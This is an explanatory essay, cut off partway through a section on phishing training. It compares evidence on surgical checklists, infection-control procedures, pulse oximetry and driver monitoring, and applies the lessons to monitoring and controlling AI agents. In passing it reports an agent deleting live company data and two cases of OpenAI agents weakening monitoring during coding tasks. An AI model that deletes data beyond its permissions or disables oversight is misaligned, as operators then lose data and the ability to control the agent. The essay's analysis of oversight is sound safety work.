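The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team checks who the patient is, what the operation is, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and whether the needle and sponge count is complete. Everyone also introduces themselves by name and role.

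*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a checklist at eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial at two hospitals in Norway. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers a whole province after its government told hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

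| | Eight cities | Norway | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, no comparison group | Five surgical specialties adopt the checklist in random order | Before and after, 101 hospitals |
| Operations without and with the checklist in place | 3,733 and 3,955 | 2,212 and 3,083 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% | 3.86% to 3.82% (could be chance) |
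| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (could be chance) | 0.71% to 0.65% (could be chance) |

The eight-city result is striking given how little the checklist cost. Each hospital introduced it within a month. The only items that needed much money were antibiotics and the pulse oximeter, a device that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, and all eight hospitals already had both but used them inconsistently. The checklist asks the team to confirm that the oximeter is on the patient and working. At the hospital that used oximeters least, this written procedure raised their use from 69 per cent of patients to 91 per cent.

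It is less clear how the checklist reduced complications. At the same hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, so it is easy to understand why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. But at another hospital, 94 per cent of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure hardly changed, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The team briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before.

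Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the theatre did not explain the improvement, but this only partly rules out the effect because staff knew about the study even when nobody was watching. The researchers had also told each hospital where its care fell short before it adopted the checklist, so measurement played some part in the result.

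The Norwegian trial deals with some of these problems by using a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group starts without the new procedure and the groups adopt it one after another, in random order. For much of the trial, only some groups are using the procedure, so researchers can separate its effect from a general improvement in care. The trial lasted ten months and covered five specialties, including heart surgery and neurosurgery.

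Sources cite two different complication rates from the trial. Haugen (2018), in *Safe Surgery Program Meeting*, gives 12.4 per cent for all operations after a specialty had switched to the checklist. Physician's Weekly quotes 11.5 per cent, which covers only the patients whose teams used the checklist. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, the published analysis left out about a quarter of the operations in the checklist phase because staff had not complied, and nobody investigated why. If staff skipped the checklist for the sickest patients, leaving those patients out would make the checklist look more effective than it was. The higher figure avoids this problem and still represents a fall of more than a third.

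The reviewers also note that patients in the checklist group were more likely to have emergency surgery. Emergencies usually go worse than planned operations, so this difference probably hid some of the benefit. The other randomised trial in their review, with 700 patients at one hospital in India, found fewer deaths but no change in the overall complication rate. The trials make it likely that a surgical checklist can prevent harm, though they cover only three hospitals.

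Urbach and colleagues' Ontario study is the main reason to doubt that it usually does. It had far more data than any other study, and complications barely changed. Deaths fell slightly, but the result is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. The study can't establish whether the difference was real, but if all of it were, it would amount to about 60 fewer deaths across the province in three months, an excellent result for a single sheet of paper.

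### Catheter infections in Michigan

Bacteria can enter the blood through a central venous catheter, a tube that doctors place in a large vein. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tried to prevent the resulting infections with five established practices in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. According to MDedge, the practices included washing hands, using full sterile barriers while inserting the catheter, and cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.

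The incident rate in this study was the number of infections per 1,000 catheter-days. Relias Media's *Cheap, low-tech methods can slash infection rates* reports that the data covered 375,757 catheter-days. After 16 to 18 months, the median rate had fallen from 2.7 to zero and the mean from 7.7 to 1.4. A median of zero means at least half the units had no infections in that period. Small units can have none by chance, so the mean is more informative. *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a summary from the agency that funded the study, puts the sustained reduction at 66 per cent.

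The Michigan units that people often cite as a success for written procedures also measured their infection rates every three months and received the results, so staff could see whether their efforts were working. The study had no comparison group and did not test the five practices without the measurement. The practices and the measurement probably both helped, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

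### Why the results differ

One reason is that there was less harm to prevent in Ontario. Patients there had a complication rate about a third of that in the eight-city study, three-fifths went home the same day, and a fifth were having eye operations. A checklist cannot prevent many deaths among people very unlikely to die. This is only part of the explanation, because Ontario's emergency patients had a much higher risk of death, and the fall in their death rate could also have been due to chance. Urbach and colleagues also relied on administrative records, which capture complications less well than the direct follow-up that Haynes and colleagues used.

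Another reason may be that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010, but these figures were self-reported and the government published them. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubts the reported compliance.

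Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Patients whose teams completed it had 77 per cent lower odds of death than patients before its introduction. Patients did no better than before when teams completed only part of it, and worse when teams skipped it. These numbers don't isolate the checklist's effect, because teams are more likely to skip the paperwork when they are rushing to save a dying patient. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) examined how well teams in Norway used the checklist and also linked using all three parts to better care and outcomes.

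Coaching is a third possible explanation. Haynes and colleagues visited every hospital, held a teleconference with each local team and supplied a training video. Ontario did not require team training, but most of its hospitals ran some sort of educational programme, so if training explains the difference, its quality must matter a good deal. In a Longwoods article, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and worried that patients would suffer if hospitals took its findings seriously.

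The BetterBirth trial suggests that coaching people to follow a procedure is not always enough to prevent harm. Semrau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned birth centres in India to receive coaching in a childbirth checklist or to carry on as usual. Coached staff followed more of the recommended practices, but deaths and serious complications did not differ significantly between the two groups. This could happen because a procedure leaves out the main causes of harm, or because staff lack the skills or supplies to deal with a problem once they notice it.

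Finally, a programme can get credit for an improvement that was already under way. Infections also fell during Matching Michigan, England's version of the Michigan programme, but training staff did not noticeably speed up the decline. The evaluators concluded that the decline was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control. This makes Michigan's result harder to interpret, since that programme had no comparison group that could have revealed such a trend.

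Medical checklists in general have a similar record. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* found some improvements in acute hospitals but no consistent pattern, and rated all the studies from intensive care and emergency departments as having a high risk of bias. The evidence suggests that a short procedure can prevent a lot of harm where basic steps are often missed and the team actually uses it, but that ordering everyone to adopt one achieves much less.

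### When rules drift away from the work

A more basic objection is that rules pile up and stop describing what people do. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reviews research on why many industries have stopped getting safer and suggests that an emphasis on compliance may be partly to blame. It distinguishes between work as managers imagine it and work as staff perform it. No procedure can cover every situation, and some people have died because they followed one strictly, so experienced staff have to judge when a procedure fits and when to adapt it.

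Dekker and Pitzer also question the common argument that rules should be stricter because investigators so often find a broken rule behind an accident. A broken rule is only evidence of a cause if it is more common before accidents than at other times. Suppose investigators find a broken rule in nine out of ten accidents, but staff also break a rule on nine out of ten ordinary days. The investigators' findings would then not be evidence that breaking rules causes accidents.

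Dekker and Pitzer's review cites a study of construction safety that ranked written policies among the least effective measures. Support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement ranked highest. Dekker and Pitzer also describe "fantasy documents", paperwork that makes a risk look controlled when it isn't. Their examples include completed audits and safety cases, which complicates the case for more of both in AI. The oil company BP warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. Two years later, a blowout at its Macondo well killed 11 people.

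PTQ (2026), a refining industry magazine, cites data from the ASM Consortium that attribute 29 per cent of failures to people not following procedures. It suggests that many of these people had good reason. A refinery replaces equipment, nobody updates the instructions, and the operators work out a better method and teach it to each other. After this happens a few times, they stop trusting even the instructions that are correct.

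Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, operators departed from the written start-up procedure in several ways, including leaving a valve in manual mode instead of automatic and heating the unit too fast. Investigators blamed managers for failing to keep procedures up to date. The refinery's instruments did not prevent the explosion either. One alarm was faulty and nobody had repaired it, and someone acknowledged a working alarm without acting on it.

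Supporters of procedures can also use that last point, because neglect ruins instruments as well as documents. Dekker and Pitzer criticise measurement as strongly as procedures. They describe companies that collect vast numbers of incident reports and monitoring records but barely analyse them, and they warn that targets for low injury numbers encourage people to hide injuries. The construction study also put record-keeping and incident investigation in the same low-yield group as written policies.

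Supporters can also reply that the objection applies mainly to long procedures that nobody maintains. A 19-item list that a team reads aloud is very different from a policy manual. This reply is reasonable, but maintenance takes staff time, which makes procedures more expensive than they first appear. An AI agent's model, tools and permissions may change several times a year, so its procedures could go out of date much faster than a refinery's. PTQ argues that paper procedures cannot detect a skipped step or produce a record that anyone could check. If a company adds software to do these things, that software is a monitoring tool.

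Dekker and Pitzer accept that the surgical checklist has helped in many cases. They say this is because teams use it before surgery starts, in an "island" of relative calm where events are fairly predictable. Procedures are less suited to fast, unpredictable work.

The same distinction is useful for AI agents. Nobody could have consulted a checklist during the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its data, but the firm had time to use one earlier, when it gave the agent access. A short list of questions could have covered whether the agent's tokens allowed it to delete live data and whether the backups were on a separate volume. Someone would still have had to answer honestly and then change the permissions or move the backups. The list would have taken almost no effort to write, and most of the protection would have come from the technical changes it prompted.

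## The case that measurement and procedure work only together

Like a checklist, a monitor at PocketOS would have protected the data only if it had prompted someone or something to act in time. People who favour combining measurement with procedure think most safeguards work this way. In their view, safety depends on detecting a problem, deciding what to do, acting, and then checking whether the action worked, and a failure at any step makes the others ineffective.

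Almost everyone would agree that monitors and procedures work better together. The claim that neither prevents many incidents alone is much stronger, and testing it requires studies that separate the effects of measuring a hazard from those of responding to it.

### Safety as a control problem

The theory behind this position comes from engineering. Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of failures that starts with a root cause. In *Safety-III*, Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects both the chain and the root cause. She argues that an accident happens because the people, devices and rules around a hazard did not keep it under control, and that investigators should find out why they did not.

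An investigator looking for a root cause at PocketOS might trace the deletion to the agent and stop there. An investigator using Leveson's approach would also ask why the agent's token allowed it to delete live data, why the backups were on the same volume, and whose job it was to notice.

Leveson treats procedures, protocols and organisational structures as engineered, like pacemakers and information systems. On this view, a company's monitors and rules are parts of one design, and the value of each depends on the other.

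She also warns against confusing reliability with safety. A gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, a monitor could deliver every alert to an inbox nobody reads, and an employee could faithfully follow a procedure written for last year's agent.

Leveson's evidence comes mostly from comparing industries. American hospitals have tried checklists, new technology and many other improvements since an influential 1999 report on medical error, but progress has been limited outside a few targeted areas. Leveson blames uncoordinated, piecemeal efforts. Aviation treated safety as a property of the whole system and improved greatly. Many of its most effective changes were social and organisational. She also cites a 2014 US government report that credits improvements in hospital safety to broad changes,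 including changes in how hospitals are paid and share information.

This comparison is suggestive, but hospitals differ from airlines in too many ways for it to count as a test. For example, their patients are already ill. Some narrow programmes also seem to have worked, including the surgical checklist in Norway.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who supervise AI systems. It defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has the power to take it. Otherwise the company has made her responsible for preventing harm without enabling her to do so, which the paper calls an illusion of control. An employee at the booking company who receives every alert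 but cannot revoke the agent's access would be in this position.

The paper also divides oversight into layers that work at different speeds. In one example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects a mistaken report for one patient, while a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients and may retrain the model. A hospital could do one of these jobs well and neglect the other. The paper is a framework, though, and it says that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

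### Pulse oximetry: a response without a benefit

Medicine has tested part of this theory with the pulse oximeter, the blood-oxygen monitor on the surgical checklist. In the largest trial, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to have oximetry or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones. The results let us follow the loop from detection to outcome.

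| Outcome in the Danish trial | With oximetry | Without oximetry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Patient received more than 3 litres of oxygen a minute in recovery | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Patient left recovery with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Patient had one or more complications | 10% | 9.4% |
| Patient died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Staff did respond to the monitor, so inaction doesn't explain why it failed. They gave more oxygen and more naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids on breathing. Their response also seems to have reduced low blood oxygen, the problem the device was measuring. In one of the smaller trials, all the patients wore oximeters, but staff could see the readings for only one of the two groups. Patients in that group had between 1.5 and three times less low blood oxygen in the recovery room. Yet although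 staff detected and largely corrected the problem, patients in the large trial had about as many complications as before.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes no difference to the outcome. If so, most of the events that the oximeters revealed would not have harmed anyone. This is a problem for the view that measurement and procedure are enough together, because they can work perfectly while controlling something that has little effect on harm. The booking company could halve the number of unusual commands its agent issues without preventing any harmful deletions, if most harmful deletions look ordinary.

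Oximeters could still be useful despite the trial's result. Patients without one still had an anaesthetist, and Danish hospitals had high standards of care, so the device may help more where staff are less likely to notice trouble by other means. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, though probably not a big one, because it was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 per cent.

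Deaths are harder to study because they are rare. Only seven deaths in the Danish trial were possibly due to the anaesthetic, three with oximetry and four without. None of the randomised trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths, according to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, an analysis of the device's costs and benefits.

Oximetry may also have helped with particular problems. Fewer patients with oximetry showed signs that their heart muscle was short of blood (12, against 26 without it), but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. Another trial in the review followed 1,219 patients after heart or chest surgery. Staff sent 8 of the 589 with continuous oximetry back to intensive care for lung problems, compared with 27 of the 630 without it. But total transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly, and 14 patients died in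 each group. Experts surveyed for *Defining, Evaluating, and Managing Postoperative Respiratory Depression* agreed that continuous oximetry detects more cases of low oxygen after surgery, and that studies have found no significant difference in intensive care transfers or length of stay.

Anaesthetists were far more impressed with oximeters than the results justified. Eighteen per cent of those in the Danish trial said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80 per cent felt more secure with one. Experts who examined legal claims over breathing problems under anaesthesia judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72 per cent of the bad outcomes. Pedersen and colleagues point out that such reviews have no comparison group. The two government studies of aircraft terrain warnings relied on similar hindsight. A company should be cautious when a vendor says which past incidents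 its monitor would have caught.

### Warning lights, coaches and logbooks

Road transport offers better support for combining instruments with people. An in-vehicle monitoring system records events such as harsh braking and can turn on a light in the cab to alert the driver. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the light was enough. The study collected data from 315 vehicles over about two years at two companies, one in local trucking and one supporting oil and gas operations. Some drivers got feedback from the lights alone, some also got coaching from a supervisor who reviewed videos of their driving with them, and a control group got neither.

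The lights alone did not reduce risky driving compared with the control group. Lights combined with coaching did, and drivers who received both also became less likely to drive without a seat belt. The reduction in risky driving lasted through roughly three months of follow-up after the feedback and coaching stopped. CDC puts the reduction from lights and coaching at 43 per cent among drivers of light vehicles in company fleets.

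This is close to what the systems view predicts. The monitor detected harsh braking in both cases, but with the light, drivers had to decide for themselves whether it mattered. A supervisor could explain what went wrong and had the authority to expect something different. *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety* (Pradhan, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in a long-haul trucking fleet that introduced monitoring with feedback. Drivers who received the feedback improved significantly more than those who did not, but the fleet had not assigned them at random, so this evidence is weaker.

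The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of coaching, because the videos were an additional measurement. A video can show that a driver braked hard because a child ran into the road, which a count of harsh braking cannot. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better information rather than from the supervisor. The study also didn't test coaching without monitoring, so it provides evidence that this monitoring needed coaching to be effective, but not that the reverse is true.

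A larger gap is that Bell and colleagues measured risky driving, not crashes. NIOSH, the US research agency for workplace safety, concludes that monitors can be effective when employers pair them with video-based coaching. But it also asks whether drivers who brake hard more often have more crashes. If they don't, coaching them to brake gently might not prevent crashes, just as giving oxygen to patients who would have recovered anyway doesn't change whether they recover.

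Many countries limit how long truck drivers may work without rest, but paper logs are easy to falsify. The United States therefore requires many drivers to use electronic devices that record their hours. These devices combine measurement and procedure, since the recorded hours make the written limit easier to enforce.

Truck drivers interviewed for *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* described how electronic work diaries use sounds and messages to warn them that a rest break is due. Thirty-three participants discussed how such devices might improve rest and compliance. These are drivers' opinions, not crash figures. A log measures hours at the wheel, and a driver who slept badly can be exhausted while still within the limit. He might also drive faster to finish before his hours run out. A company could therefore comply almost perfectly with the limit and see little change in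 crashes.

### Written rules that require instruments

Anaesthesia has also long had written rules requiring staff to use monitors. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted such standards in the 1980s, and Pedersen and colleagues note that many departments and professional societies have done so too. The American Society of Anesthesiologists requires its members to monitor oxygenation continuously during anaesthesia, according to *Pulse Oximetry*, a review for clinicians.

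Such a standard is hard to credit to either measurement or procedure alone. It is a procedure, but a hospital without monitors could not follow it, and a hospital with monitors but no standard might leave them unused, much as two airlines disabled their terrain warning systems. Supporters of combining the two see this as a typical case, in which the written rule is worth following because it ensures that people use the instrument.

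*Pulse Oximetry* credits the device with reducing anaesthesia-related deaths and injuries, and Leveson cites anaesthesiology as a field that has successfully applied safety engineering. This is hard to reconcile with the Danish trial. The improvement may have come from many changes at once, with oximetry a small part. Studies that compare hospitals before and after they adopted oximeters cannot isolate the effect of oximetry, because other things changed over the same years, as *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* points out.

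In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten written practices for AI agents resemble these standards and are voluntary. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

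The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. They exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The booking agent deleting current reservations by itself could be a control incident. If it deleted them because someone had hidden an instruction in a customer's email, the agencies would not treat this primarily as a control incident, though it would still be an AI deployment incident in the wider sense.

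National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices, which fall into five stages. The table gives examples from each stage and separates what an organisation must build from what its people must write, decide or rehearse.

| Stage | Build or operate | Write, decide or rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Minimal access for the agent; an approved list of network addresses; a way to stop it quickly | Instructions that state the task and its limits; a policy for defined scenarios; drills |
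| Detect | Monitors on the model, its software, the host computer and the network | A definition of what each agent may do |
| Respond | Automatic shutdown of the affected agent; logs that it cannot alter | Checks of key facts by people |
| Recover | Clean copies of the software; a replay of the incident against the new controls | A record of the decision to restart and the remaining risk |
| Report | Channels for sharing evidence | Notices to affected parties, government and, where appropriate, the public |

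Much of this document consists of instructions to use instruments and barriers. Even the policy for defined scenarios comes with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. But some of the written parts serve a purpose that no monitor could. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. If the booking company's monitor stops working on a Saturday, someone must already have decided whether the agent may continue without it.

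Replaying an incident also lets a company check whether its fix works, a step that companies often neglect. After an unauthorised deletion, the booking company could run the same commands against its improved controls, on a copy of the database, to see whether the controls would now stop the deletion. A new rule in the staff handbook would be much harder to check.

Other official bodies also pair measurement with response. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) proposes judging AI systems by whether people can see what a system is doing (observability) and contain it (controllability). It warns that an organisation unable to establish the extent of an incident may have to suspend far more than necessary. In their monitoring report for NIST, Rao and colleagues record repeated calls for guidance on methods, which suggests that some organisations want to monitor but do not know how.

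The agreement among these bodies is some evidence that practitioners find both parts necessary, but it doesn't show that organisations following the advice have fewer incidents. The October practices are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce incidents, and the agencies don't rank them by cost or benefit. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If so, companies may adopt them for legal reasons long before anyone has measured their effect.

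### Finding the weakest step

A simple calculation makes the systems view more useful to a company with limited money. Suppose that an agent has begun a harmful action. The share of such actions that the company stops is:

**share stopped = detection × response × successful stop**

Detection is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. Response is the share of those flags that someone acts on, and successful stop is the share of those responses that end the action before it does harm. The figures below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the steps are independent, so improving one leaves the others unchanged.

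| Company | Detection | Response | Successful stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good monitor, slow staff | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 43% |
| A with a better monitor | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 45% |
| A with a better response | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 77% |
| B: poor monitor, alert staff | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 24% |
| B with a better monitor | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 65% |
| B with a better response | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 27% |

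Out of 100 harmful actions at Company A, the monitor flags 95, and staff act on about half of those and stop 43 in time. With a nearly perfect monitor, they would stop only two more. If they acted on nine alerts in ten, they would stop 34 more, and a written rota with clear authority to shut the agent down might be enough for that. Company B already has staff who respond to alerts, so it should buy a better monitor.

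The weakest step also limits the share of harmful actions a company can stop. If Company A's staff act on half the alerts, the company cannot stop more than half of the harmful actions, however well the other steps work. The total falls to zero only if a step never works. This limit is the most defensible version of the claim that measurement and procedure work only together.

Which step to improve first also depends on price. At Company A, improving the response prevents about 19 times as many incidents as improving the monitor, so improving the monitor would be the better purchase only if it cost less than a nineteenth as much. A company might sensibly delay fixing its weakest step if the fix is very expensive and another step is cheap to improve.

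The formula also shows why automatic stops are attractive. If Company A connects its monitor to a program that acts on every flag, response rises to 1 and the share stopped rises to 86 per cent, assuming the program ends the action as often as staff did when they responded. That is a higher share than a large improvement in staff response would achieve. But the program would also interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor flagged it by mistake.

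### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes time only as part of a successful stop. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS is an example. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers the same workshop, notes that stopping an agent may also take more than disconnecting one computer, because agents can reach several tools and connected services.

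The steps are probably not independent either. Company B could raise detection from 0.3 to 0.8 by making its monitor more sensitive, but this might cause so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. If their response fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the company would stop 36 per cent of harmful actions instead of 65. An agent can also disable a safeguard. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report in The Verge, describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring during coding tasks.

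Leveson would probably object to the whole approach, because she rejects the idea that hazards come from a simple sequence of failures, and her definition of safety puts little emphasis on probabilities. Multiplying three numbers treats the loop as a one-way sequence and leaves out the possibility that staff learn from one incident and change how they handle the next. This criticism is fair if the formula is meant to describe an organisation, but weaker if a company uses it only to notice that it has spent heavily on detection while half its alerts go unanswered.

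The formula also covers only harmful actions that are already under way and leaves out anything that might have prevented them. Suppose Company A removes some of its agent's permissions, and this halves the number of harmful actions the agent attempts. The company will then have half as many incidents, the same reduction it would get by raising the share of harmful actions it stops from 43 to 71 per cent. A checklist before deployment might prompt this change without a monitor.

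Finally, the formula gives every action the same weight and is based on the assumption that the monitor checks for the right thing. A company that stops 90 per cent of duplicate emails but none of its data leaks has a good average despite a serious problem. In the oximetry trial, better scores for detection and response did not reduce complications, which is a warning about choosing the wrong target.

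### The objection that "both" is not an answer

Critics can reasonably say that "do both" doesn't help someone with a fixed budget. If the booking company has £20,000 and splits it evenly, it could end up with an incomplete monitor and a policy that nobody has time to maintain. The principle also seems to justify any purchase, because every safeguard is useful in combination with something.

The reply is that the company should first find out which step is weakest, and this need not take much effort. The October practices include drills, and the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci propose would serve the same purpose. The booking company could stage 20 harmful deletions on a copy of its database, without warning the staff on duty, and record how many the monitor flags, how many alerts someone answers and how quickly. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. If staff answered ten alerts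 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 per cent. But the company would still know that its staff do not reliably respond, and that it should probably hold off on a better monitor.

This reply partly supports putting measurement first, because the company has to measure its own safeguards before it can spend the rest of its money sensibly. But the test may well show that the company should next buy training or a clearer procedure. It also covers only hazards the company has thought to stage.

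A more awkward objection is that the systems view can explain any result. If a monitor fails to reduce incidents, supporters of the view can blame the response. If staff responded and nothing improved, as in the oximetry trial, they can say that the loop controlled the wrong hazard. Both explanations may be true, but a theory that fits every outcome gives little guidance. The weakest-step version is easier to test because it predicts which investment will prevent more incidents. The study of warning lights fits that prediction, though Bell and colleagues did not design it as a test, and nobody appears to have tested the prediction with AI agents.

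The bold claim that neither tools nor procedures achieve much alone also has counterexamples, such as the automatic brakes on British trains. Supporters of the systems view can accept this, because such a device senses, decides and acts by itself. Their view requires a complete loop of these three steps, which may not require spending on both tools and written procedures. The booking company's block on bulk deletions would be a complete loop for that one hazard, and the company could spend the rest of its money on hazards for which it has a rule that nobody checks or an alarm that nobody answers.

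## Whether results from physical industries apply to hazards that are not physical

Train protection systems, terrain warning systems and oximeters all measure something physical, such as speed, height or the oxygen in a patient's blood. Some AI incidents are as easy to measure. If an agent deletes bookings, the company can count the missing ones. But if the company's AI model gives customers bad advice, or treats those from one district worse than others, there may be nothing obvious to measure, and nobody may notice for months. How much a company can learn from physical industries depends largely on which of these harms it wants to prevent.

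### What a gas detector has

The carbon monoxide sensors in US mines have four features that make their readings useful:

- A unit: ten parts per million means the same thing in every mine.
- A calibration standard: a technician can expose the sensor to bottled gas of a known concentration and adjust it if the reading is wrong.
- A known link from the reading to harm: carbon monoxide is poisonous, and a rising level suggests a fire.
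- A threshold: the alarm sounds at a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to debate it while the mine fills with smoke.

A test of whether an AI model deceives people has none of these in the same form. The result might be the percentage of test conversations in which the model misled someone, but a different set of conversations would give a different percentage. Testers cannot check their test against a model known to be exactly 10 per cent deceptive, because no laboratory supplies one. Nobody knows how many more customers would be harmed if the figure rose from 2 to 4 per cent, so any threshold is hard to defend. A bias test is better in one respect, because anyone can count how often a model refuses people from each group, but it is difficult to agree on which differences count as bias.

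*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) explains why these problems are common in AI. Attributes such as fairness, capability and robustness overlap and often lack clear definitions. Testers usually have to infer them from signs such as scores on a standard set of questions. AI systems also change as developers retrain them, so a different score may reflect a change in the system or a fault in the test.

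### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Suppose a company wants to compare how sycophantic two AI models are, meaning how readily they tell people what they want to hear. Testers find 100 questions that both models answer correctly, reply "I think that's wrong" to each answer, and count how often each model gives in. Model A gives in 30 times and Model B 5 times, so B looks less sycophantic.

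The testers then take 100 questions that each model gets wrong and tell it the right answer. Model B again changes its answer only 5 times. The first test couldn't distinguish this stubbornness from honesty. Neither test would catch a model that praises a customer's terrible business plan.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes validity from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. The first sycophancy test could be highly reliable, giving Model B the same score every week, and still be a poor indicator of whether customers can trust it.

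*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind that affected patients in the United States. A machine learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients used each patient's healthcare costs as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Healthcare costs have a unit and are recorded to the cent, but they were not a valid measure of illness, because wider inequalities lead Black patients to spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions. The model therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers missed the problem even though they were explicitly concerned about bias.

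### Observable and diffuse harms

Some AI harms are directly observable. They happen at a particular time and leave a record, and almost everyone agrees that something went wrong. Others are diffuse, meaning they are spread thinly over many people, appear late, or are open to dispute.

| Harm | What someone can count | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Missing records; hours of lost service | Very little |
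| Unauthorised login | Entries in the access log | What the intruder did with the data |
| Discrimination | Decisions about each group | Which differences are unfair, and what caused them |
| Misinformation | Wrong answers in a sample | Who believed them, and what they did as a result |
| Dependence on an AI model | Hours of use | Whether the use helps or harms the person |

New York City gave businesses a chatbot to help them understand the law, and some of its incorrect answers put employees and renters at risk of having their rights violated. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a workshop discussion of the case. Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, pointed out that the people harmed would have to know which law a business was breaking and then file a complaint. A city that monitored complaints might therefore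 not have noticed the problem.

But a lawyer could have asked the chatbot 50 questions before its launch and checked the answers. For observable harms, monitoring a system in use has a stronger record than testing it beforehand. The chatbot case suggests that testing may work better for some diffuse harms, because a wrong answer is easier to detect than the damage it causes.

Physical harms can also be diffuse. For example, lung disease caused by dust can take decades to appear. At the same workshop, David Bates of Harvard cited a study in which one in four hospital inpatients came to harm, and said that some safety efforts in medicine rely on people reporting problems spontaneously. So whether people can see the harm soon and agree that it is harm probably matters more than whether the hazard is physical.

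### Phishing training

Cybersecurity is closer to AI than mining is, because its hazards are digital and attackers adapt to defences. In a phishing email, an attacker tries to trick someone into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

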